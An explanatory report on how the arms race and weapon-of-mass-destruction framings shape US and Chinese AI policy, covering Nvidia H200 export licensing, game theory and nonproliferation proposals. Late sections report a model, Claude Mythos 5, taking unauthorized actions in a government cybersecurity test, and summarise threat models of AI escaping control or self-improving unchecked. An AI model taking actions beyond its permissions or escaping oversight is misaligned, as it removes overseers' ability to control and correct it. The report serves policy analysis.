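# The arms race and weapon-of-mass-destruction framings of AI in the United States and China

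## What the two frames say and the ideas behind them

Two descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI) shape much of the United States' security policy and part of China's. In one, the two countries are in an arms race that only one can win. In the other, advanced AI belongs in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments should keep it from spreading. Political scientists call such a description a "frame". As Robert Entman defined the term in a 1993 article, framing a problem means selecting some facts about it, naming a cause and suggesting a remedy. A frame may well be accurate, but people who accept one have usually accepted most of its remedy too, often without noticing.

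In the arms race frame, AI development is a contest between the United States and China in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the weapon-of-mass-destruction (WMD) frame, advanced AI is comparable to such a weapon, and governments must prevent its spread.

### One chip, two descriptions

The H200 is a chip that the American company Nvidia designs for training and running AI models. It is not Nvidia's newest, but Chinese chips cannot yet match it, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

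The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and justified the change by the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Several of the conditions concern America's position relative to China. Chinese orders may not delay American ones, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. This cap makes sense if the worry is China's total computing power. Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users with ties to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and a few other places. Such a list makes sense if the worry is what a particular user might do.

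People who see the sale as a move in a race ask who gets ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, as saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* recounts that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But someone who believes in the race just as firmly could want the sale stopped because the chips would speed up Chinese AI, so the frame alone doesn't settle whether to allow it.

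People who see the sale as proliferation focus on who obtains a dangerous technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). If that comparison holds, the cap on volume makes no sense, because nobody would license the sale of warheads to North Korea on condition that Americans kept twice as many. Amodei also reasoned in terms of the race. In the same interview, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), he said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking, a lead the country could give away.

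Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but by November 2026 about 600,000 of them sat in Hong Kong while Chinese officials withheld permission for large imports. The officials were reluctant to deepen the country's dependence on American technology. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China seems to be acting more like a competitor in a long industrial contest than like a state passing up a weapon.

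### The arms race frame, premise by premise

The White House summarizes the arms race frame on the web page of its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The full argument has four premises.

1. AI will largely decide which state has the strongest economy and the strongest armed forces.
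2. China wants the same thing from AI as the United States does, and is close enough to get it first.
3. Whoever comes first gains something that the runner-up cannot easily win back.
4. China would not slow down if the United States did, so American restraint would only hand over the lead.

In the arms race framing, the United States should build AI faster, remove domestic rules that cause delay, sell American AI to as much of the world as possible, and slow China down where the drawbacks are acceptable.

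The case for racing depends heavily on how strongly one reads the premise about coming first. In the White House's version, the winner sets standards and gains economic and security benefits. In the strongest version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. Only the strongest version could justify risking catastrophe to gain a few months. If China is pursuing something else, or if leads in AI fade quickly, much of the urgency disappears, even though the technology is just as important. Politicians, company heads and researchers who hold the race view offer arguments for each premise.

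### The WMD frame, premise by premise

1. Advanced AI gives its user, or soon will, a large uplift toward mass killing or destruction. Uplift is the added ability that an AI system gives a person to do harm, compared with other available help, such as a textbook or a search engine.
2. Some of the people, groups or states that could obtain such a system would use it that way, or would lose control of it, and the threat of punishment would not stop all of them.
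3. Defences are too weak or too slow, so a single failure could be intolerable.
4. The capability depends on a few scarce things that governments and companies can guard.

These ideas lead to a programme of denying scarce resources to dangerous actors, protecting those resources from theft, and withholding the most capable models from general release.

The main scarce resources are compute and model weights. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

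Advocates of control often treat chips as the counterpart of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, reports two limits to the comparison: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike reactor fuel, stolen weights can be copied and shared with everyone.

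James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) goes further and denies that AI has any "chokepoint", arguing that a country with weaker chips can combine more of them or find workarounds in software. Prices suggest that replacing the best chips is harder than that. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's own import limits cause some of the scarcity, but buyers with good substitutes would not pay such a premium.

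### Where the remedies collide

The arms race frame favors moving fast and selling widely, while the nonproliferation frame favors restricting access. Both support protecting model weights from Chinese spies and, for many people, denying China the best chips. They conflict over how much access everyone other than China should have.

The Action Plan calls for exporting the American "technology stack", from chips to finished applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) quotes it. Someone who sees AI as a race would count each such customer as a country that will not build on Chinese technology, while someone worried about proliferation would see another place from which chips or weights can leak. Open-weight models divide the two camps more sharply. The plan's full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025),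 says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. But the free copying that could make a model a standard also makes it available to any terrorist with a computer able to run it.

The two frames also conflict over safety testing, because the time spent on tests gives rivals a chance to advance. Governments often pursue both remedies without resolving the conflict between them. In November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

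One way to reconcile the frames is to apply each to a different opponent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes competition and deterrence between the great powers and nonproliferation toward "rogue actors". This distinction settles who should receive chips, but it is less useful for open-weight models, because customers and rogue actors can download the same files.

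### Arms races and the security dilemma

In Samuel Huntington's definition of 1958, which political scientists still cite, an arms race is a competitive build-up of weapons in peacetime by two states or coalitions whose aims conflict or who fear each other. Lewis traces the idea's prominence to the late 19th century, when Britain built warships to keep its naval lead and its European competitors built to match or pass it. The essential element is reaction. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, put it into a pair of equations. If x and y are the armaments of two states, then

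dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure how much the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and g and h measure its standing grievances. The build-up levels off if restraint outweighs reaction (ab is greater than kl), but grows without limit if reaction outweighs restraint and the grievances are positive.

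We can apply the equations to AI by asking whether American companies would build more slowly if China did not exist. To the extent that they build to serve customers and beat one another, k is small and "arms race" is the wrong name, however fast everyone is moving. The scholars Hatz reviewed mostly reject the term for AI as a whole because they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. They accept that an arms race in military AI could be part of the wider competition.

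States can fall into such a race without wanting one. In a world without a common government, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants conflict. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis identified two conditions that make it worse, which are that attack is easier than defence and that a state cannot tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them.

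Jervis also saw that if the rival wants conquest, restraint invites attack and reassurance is a mistake. Calling the AI contest a security dilemma therefore depends on an assumption about what Beijing wants, as does calling it a race that America must win.

### Zero-sum and positive-sum contests

In a zero-sum contest, one side's gains equal the other's losses, as in chess or the division of a fixed territory. In a positive-sum one, both sides can gain, as in most trade. Arms races are usually neither. Suppose two states each score 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 when they could have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

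An agreement that each side can check would leave both better off in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a strictly zero-sum contest, where whatever helps one side hurts the other. American officials who speak of supremacy do not treat everything as zero-sum. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the competition for supremacy would not affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

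### Nonproliferation and counterproliferation

Nonproliferation is policy to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups, ordinarily through treaties, inspections and export controls. Counterproliferation, a term the Pentagon adopted in 1993, covers what a state does when those tools have failed or seem about to fail. It includes defences against the weapon and sometimes force against the people building it. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. It was a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage when no attack by the rival was imminent. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply this logic to AI in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each power can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence.

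### Securitization and threat inflation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, examines how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security. A leader or an agency declares that something valued, usually the state, faces an existential threat, and claims the right to act outside the normal rules. If the audience agrees, exceptional measures become acceptable. This political act is called securitization, and governments can use it to justify both export controls and limits on domestic debate. An issue can be securitized whether or not the threat is real.

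Threat inflation means claiming a greater danger than the facts support, and accusing someone of it requires evidence. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. The same accusation is harder to judge for AI, partly because capabilities that do not exist yet cannot be observed.

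For *Mainframes* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. It sorted the descriptions by whether the speaker wanted to explain the world, urge a change or criticize the description itself. Most were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the language to urge a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The share of AI articles that used such language peaked in 2015. The figures are provisional and end before the current generation of AI models, so they don't show how common the language is now.

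### Three contests under one word

"Race" can refer to any of three contests, which differ in who takes part and in what winning would mean.

Armed forces compete over military applications such as drones that choose targets, software that sifts intelligence, and tools for breaking into networks. This contest comes closest to Huntington's definition because each side watches the other's weapons and responds to them. It is also where arms control has precedents to draw on.

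Companies compete for commercial leadership. Lewis regards AI as "largely a business competition", with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. This competition has no finish line, the second-best firm can still prosper, and a country gains from using AI invented abroad. Governments still care about the outcome because a country gains influence when its firms supply everyone else. The White House is referring to this influence when it talks about setting standards.

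The third contest is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It is the only contest where a finish line makes sense and where people commonly argue that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Few organisations have the money and chips to attempt it.

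People often use evidence about one of these contests in arguments about another. A Chinese company that wins customers abroad with cheap models has shown commercial strength, but not that the Chinese government is close to superintelligence or even pursuing it. The H200 makes the contests easy to confuse because an army, an online shop and a laboratory that hopes to build AGI can all use the same chip. The US government's current vocabulary adds to the confusion. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. When Bessent spoke of military decisions "that SI makes", he meant military AI of any kind, most of which is nowhere near superintelligence.

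## The case that the United States is in an AI race it must win

American talk of an AI race goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017 with the aim of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan also set dates for intermediate stages, which Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, repeated as a warning at a Washington conference that November. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS put the contest on a par with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, according to Transformer's critical history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Lin (2026) observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the plan still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

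The target China published in 2017 is good evidence of what its government wanted then, but much weaker evidence of what it can do now. Americans who took up the argument later had to find other reasons.

### From a warning to a national plan

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. The commission warned in its 2021 final report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commissioners had in mind a broad contest over talent, chips and weapons, in which AGI played little part.

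AGI became central to this case after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas then spread among policymakers: AGI was close, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined them into one argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024.

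He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 if computing power kept growing and training methods kept steadily improving. A company with AGI could use huge numbers of copies for AI research and make a decade's progress in about a year, which would lead to superintelligence. During that year, a lead of months could matter as much as a lead of decades once did. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed one of the world's largest armies and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

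He thought China could still win because it builds power plants quickly and because American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that Chinese spies could take the key methods or the finished weights. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of data centres and power, much stricter security at the laboratories, and eventually a government project. He argued that once it was clear America would win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for rules against spreading the technology.

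The case for racing depends almost entirely on the year of runaway research. Without it, a lead of a few months would bring no larger advantage, and a trillion dollars is a lot to pay for such a short lead.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, formally recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, quotes the passage. The commission also wanted multiyear government contracts for AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

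The Trump administration kept the race framing, using it in the title of *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, but did not adopt the crash programme. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but the mission applies AI to scientific research in government laboratories and does not aim to build AGI.

White House statements since September 2026 still describe a race, but they now call its goal "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Trump made the change in an order of 29 September, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints. According to 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a White House statement on the order described the 2025 plan as more than 90 federal measures for winning the race. The government's new website, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, announces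 a race for Super Intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." Washington uses the term so broadly that this is not a promise to build machines cleverer than people, though a foreign reader could easily take it as one.

The Review Commission has also moved on to other worries, and now proposes measures for a long contest over supply and dependence. The AI chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, concerns "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's AI recommendations, which include independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. The commission also wants chip exporters to prove that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

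### Military advantage

Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, put the military argument plainly when he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". This claim has good historical support. Britain and France had tanks in the First World War, but by 1940 the German army had found better ways to combine them with radios and aircraft.

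However, the example is about using a technology well, and the countries that had it first lost the campaign. If Wang is right, the Pentagon should buy AI faster and train its forces to use it. It doesn't follow that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one.

The Review Commission reports that the People's Liberation Army is actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which cites CNBC. This is evidence that the two countries are competing in military AI, which hardly anyone disputes.

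Aschenbrenner's military argument is much stronger. A superintelligence might find submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now safely hidden, and a state that lost those would lose its nuclear deterrent. Its rival could then disarm it before it caught up. Rendall and his co-authors list the same fear, along with the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. But even a small chance that Fearon is wrong might seem to a planner to justify a large effort to stay ahead. A Chinese planner can reason the same way about an American lead, and has more cause to, because the United States is ahead.

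### Political values

In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance instead of the West. OpenAI made a similar case to the Trump administration in its comments on the coming Action Plan, contrasting AI "built on democratic principles" with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party. Treasury Secretary Bessent has made the case in terms of safety, writing that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard.

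Part of this argument concerns censorship. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse or deflect questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If students, journalists and officials in other countries come to rely on such models, Beijing's censors will have some influence over what they learn about Taiwan or Xinjiang. The Action Plan therefore has the Commerce Department test Chinese models for censorship and adherence to the party line.

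The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. But retraining only removes the behaviour someone has noticed. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns in a joint congressional report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a good reason to test a model before a hospital or a power company relies on it, but it doesn't require America to reach AGI first.

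The larger worry is state power. Dario Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could help autocracies with propaganda and surveillance, and that democracies therefore need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. Retraining a model in Berlin or Nairobi would not change how Chinese police use the technology. But a government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, so a six-month American lead would do little to protect them. The argument works best as a case for stopping an autocracy from dominating other countries, and that case depends on the stronger form of the military argument being true.

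### Economic leverage

The House report compares Chinese open-weight models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment endangered American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often without anyone keeping track, and no American open-weight model performs as well for the same price. The House Committee on Homeland Security regards this as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent, and finds that "the monetization phase has begun".

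The comparison holds only in part. A network operator needs spare parts and updates from the company that made its equipment, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. Beijing's leverage has to come from what the company will want next, such as a newer version, paid hosting or technical support. The company can also switch suppliers more cheaply than a rural carrier can replace its masts. Dependence on chips and data centres is harder to undo, which is one reason Washington rushed to make a counteroffer when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

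The best evidence that such leverage is real is China's control of much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that go into missiles and drones. NDTV reports that the Trump administration is careful about pressing China on AI at all because it fears Beijing will restrict these metals again. That gives the United States good reason not to let another country supply the technology that runs its hospitals, banks and power grids. Other countries can apply the same reasoning to American AI.

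### A lead as time for safety

Many people who are frightened of advanced AI also want America to stay ahead, because they think a lead can give developers time to fix dangerous faults. A developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to do this and still arrive first, while one that is level with a rival would fall behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead partly so that America could give some of it up when the systems became hard to control.

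We can estimate roughly how long America could slow down before losing its lead. Suppose both countries now advance at the same pace, and that America then continues at a fraction a of that pace and China at a fraction c. If America is L months ahead and a is less than c, its lead lasts L/(c − a) months. In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). With a six-month lead, America could go at half speed for a year before China, still at full speed, caught up. If something also held China to three quarters of its current pace, the same lead would last two years.

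This explains why some of the people most worried about AI are also the hardest on China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes their argument that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. They want to use chip controls to slow China.

This calculation leaves out copying. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of unauthorized "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The House Committee on Homeland Security finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, slowing down American development would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and the United States would lose less of its lead than the race argument assumes. This makes it hard to argue both that China mostly copies and that it would overtake the United States during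 an American pause.

A lead also gives its holder extra time only if the holder is willing to let the lead shrink. If a company is eight months ahead of any Chinese rival but only three weeks ahead of an American competitor, it has three weeks of extra time, unless the American companies slow down together or the government makes them.

### Two meanings of winning

Officials under President Biden increasingly understood winning as reaching AGI first. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's team had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Amodei proposed a strategy for this aim, which he called an "entente" and credited to a RAND Corporation draft. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals the chips to do the same. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they sided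 with democracy, and confront the rest with a superior military. If all went well, he thought, the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Cold War ended with the democracies in the stronger position.

Sacks instead says that winning the AI race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia takes the same view and calls export controls "misguided", arguing that America wins by sharing its technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. If AGI is not near, there is little reason to rush to build it first, and a chip supplier can try to keep its customers for decades.

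Whether selling chips to China helps the United States win the race depends on the definition of winning. Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy ten thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips. Amodei would refuse, because he thinks compute largely determines who builds AGI and each chip sold slightly shortens America's lead. Sacks and Nvidia would sell, based on Huang's argument that refusing helps Chinese competitors. On this argument, the buyer would write its software for Huawei's chips instead, and its purchases would fund improvements to them until Huawei could compete for customers everywhere else.

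The last few years don't settle whether restricting chip sales to China works better than allowing them. Chinese companies have kept narrowing the gap with American models despite the controls, as NDTV notes, but nobody knows how close they would be without them. Selling has hardly been tried. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Sacks's strategy requires a buyer willing to depend on American technology, and the Chinese government has been trying hard to avoid that dependence.

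Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Under the selling policy, Chinese firms would rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. Under strict controls, Washington would withdraw the H200 licences and enforce its rules against smuggling and remote use.

| US computing power as a multiple of China's | Selling and renting | Strict controls |
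|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if China's own chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

The controls give America a bigger advantage in every row. But much of that advantage depends on how fast China's own chip industry grows, and Nvidia's central claim is that controls speed up that growth. If controls turned slow growth into quick growth, the comparison for 2030 would be 5 against 5, and America would have given up revenue and customers for nothing. If they barely affect Chinese production, which was a national priority before the controls began, the case for them is strong for anyone who thinks compute decides the contest.

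The two camps agree about much of the rest of the world, and both would rather see an ally's data centre full of American chips than Chinese ones. Few people in government keep strictly to one definition of winning. The Trump administration restricts the best chips while licensing older ones. Sacks measures victory by whose technology the world uses, yet he warned in June that America could lose its lead of six to nine months if it overregulated. Such a lead matters a great deal in a race to AGI, but it matters much less than price in a competition for customers, where a good model that is nine months old may sell very well.

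### The race argument and the slowdown calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He asked the industry to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

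Trump answered two days later at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and since America was leading China, he wanted to keep it that way. He acknowledged that some regulation might be necessary, as Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports, but blamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would never happen. He also called the warnings a "hoax" and, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, a "sick conspiracy".

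Trump was making two different arguments. One was that the danger is a hoax, in which case there is no reason to slow down even without China. The other was that the danger is real but losing to China would be worse, and only this argument depends on the race. Trump moved between the two and never said how much risk he would accept to keep the lead.

The remark about winning also doesn't address Amodei's proposal, though it is a good answer to someone who wants America to stop alone. Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorized distillation, so that the democracies' lead would stay "as large as possible" while they slowed down. He accepted most of the race argument but drew the opposite conclusion about speed. A better objection would have been that his plan needs several difficult things to work at once. Chips get past export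 controls, rival companies would have to trust one another, and a promise from Beijing to train its models more slowly would be hard to check.

Sacks attacked the companies' motives. He said that the call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer ones, and that the companies feared lawsuits over the damage their products might do. He said that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they should slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Both motives are plausible. But an AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Sacks would find the same advice very odd if someone gave it to the United States, because race advocates say the country would then lose ground to China.

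Huang also dismissed the dangers as overblown, and Trump phoned him while he was on stage at a conference on 14 September to say that robots would not take over the world. Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports that American officials suspected a woman close to him of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later under pressure from Trump. The affair strengthened those who want to deny China chips. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Trump's own Commerce Department had already acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Washington was starting to slow China down, as Amodei had asked, but it had not agreed to slow its own AI development.

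## The case for controlling advanced AI like a weapon of mass destruction

If an AI system could help a small group kill millions of people, governments would have reason to keep it from that group even if no countries were competing. This reason for restricting advanced AI is separate from the main reason the United States tightened chip controls in late 2026, which was to stay ahead of China.

People who compare AI to a weapon of mass destruction may mean that AI helps people make existing kinds of weapons, that AI is itself such a weapon, or that AI could escape human control and do as much harm as one. Someone can accept one claim and reject the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

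### Three claims behind the comparison

The claim that AI helps people make existing weapons is mostly about biology. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax. It had money but not enough knowledge, and it grew a harmless strain used in vaccines. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could give a similar group step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it. The claim is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because someone who knows exactly how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

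Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September 2026 that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*. He considers this more urgent than the danger of AI escaping human control. Researchers can test his claim because it is about existing models.

The claim that AI is itself a weapon is mostly about cyber operations. A model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them does much of the attacker's work. Until recently, only governments and very skilled hackers could carry out an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI will give individuals the same ability. In one of their examples, an attacker switches large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, and the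 power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government saw Anthropic's model Mythos as an "unprecedented cyberweapon". No cyberattack has yet killed people on anything like the scale of a nuclear bomb, so the comparison depends on attacks that cut off power or water to a great many people for a long time.

The claim about escape concerns the AI system's own behaviour, and Hendrycks and his co-authors describe three ways people could lose control of it. Companies and armies could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. Someone could deliberately release an AI agent that has no safeguards. Or a company could hand AI research over to AI systems, which might then improve themselves faster than people could check them.

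Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes both this claim and the one about biological weapons. He presented them to the UN Security Council as separate dangers in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving AI.

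There is some evidence that developers cannot fully control their systems. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic halted the training of some unreleased models after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a British government cybersecurity test. Those actions fell far short of a catastrophe, and Gates' answer for now is that "we can turn off the computer", according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*.

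The best remedy depends on which claim is true. To stop a bioterrorist, a company can train its model to refuse certain requests, and almost every government would want it to. Cyber capabilities are harder to restrict because intelligence agencies want them and defenders need them to find flaws in their own systems. If the main danger is loss of control, keeping chips from terrorists does little good, since the system may escape from a well-meaning company with excellent security. Governments would have to restrain the leading developers, which is what people who believe in the race are least willing to do.

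### From a one-sentence warning to the Security Council

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Amodei, Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not call AI a weapon or propose a policy.

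The same month, Altman and two colleagues proposed an agency for AI that they thought the world would eventually need. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs. The new agency would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and limit how developers used the results. This proposal best fits the fear of losing control of AI, because the inspectors would monitor the developers.

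Other proposals borrow from older nuclear plans. Hatz discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

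"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal, would have countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stay outside the agreement. Such a plan could easily fail for the same reason as Baruch's. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

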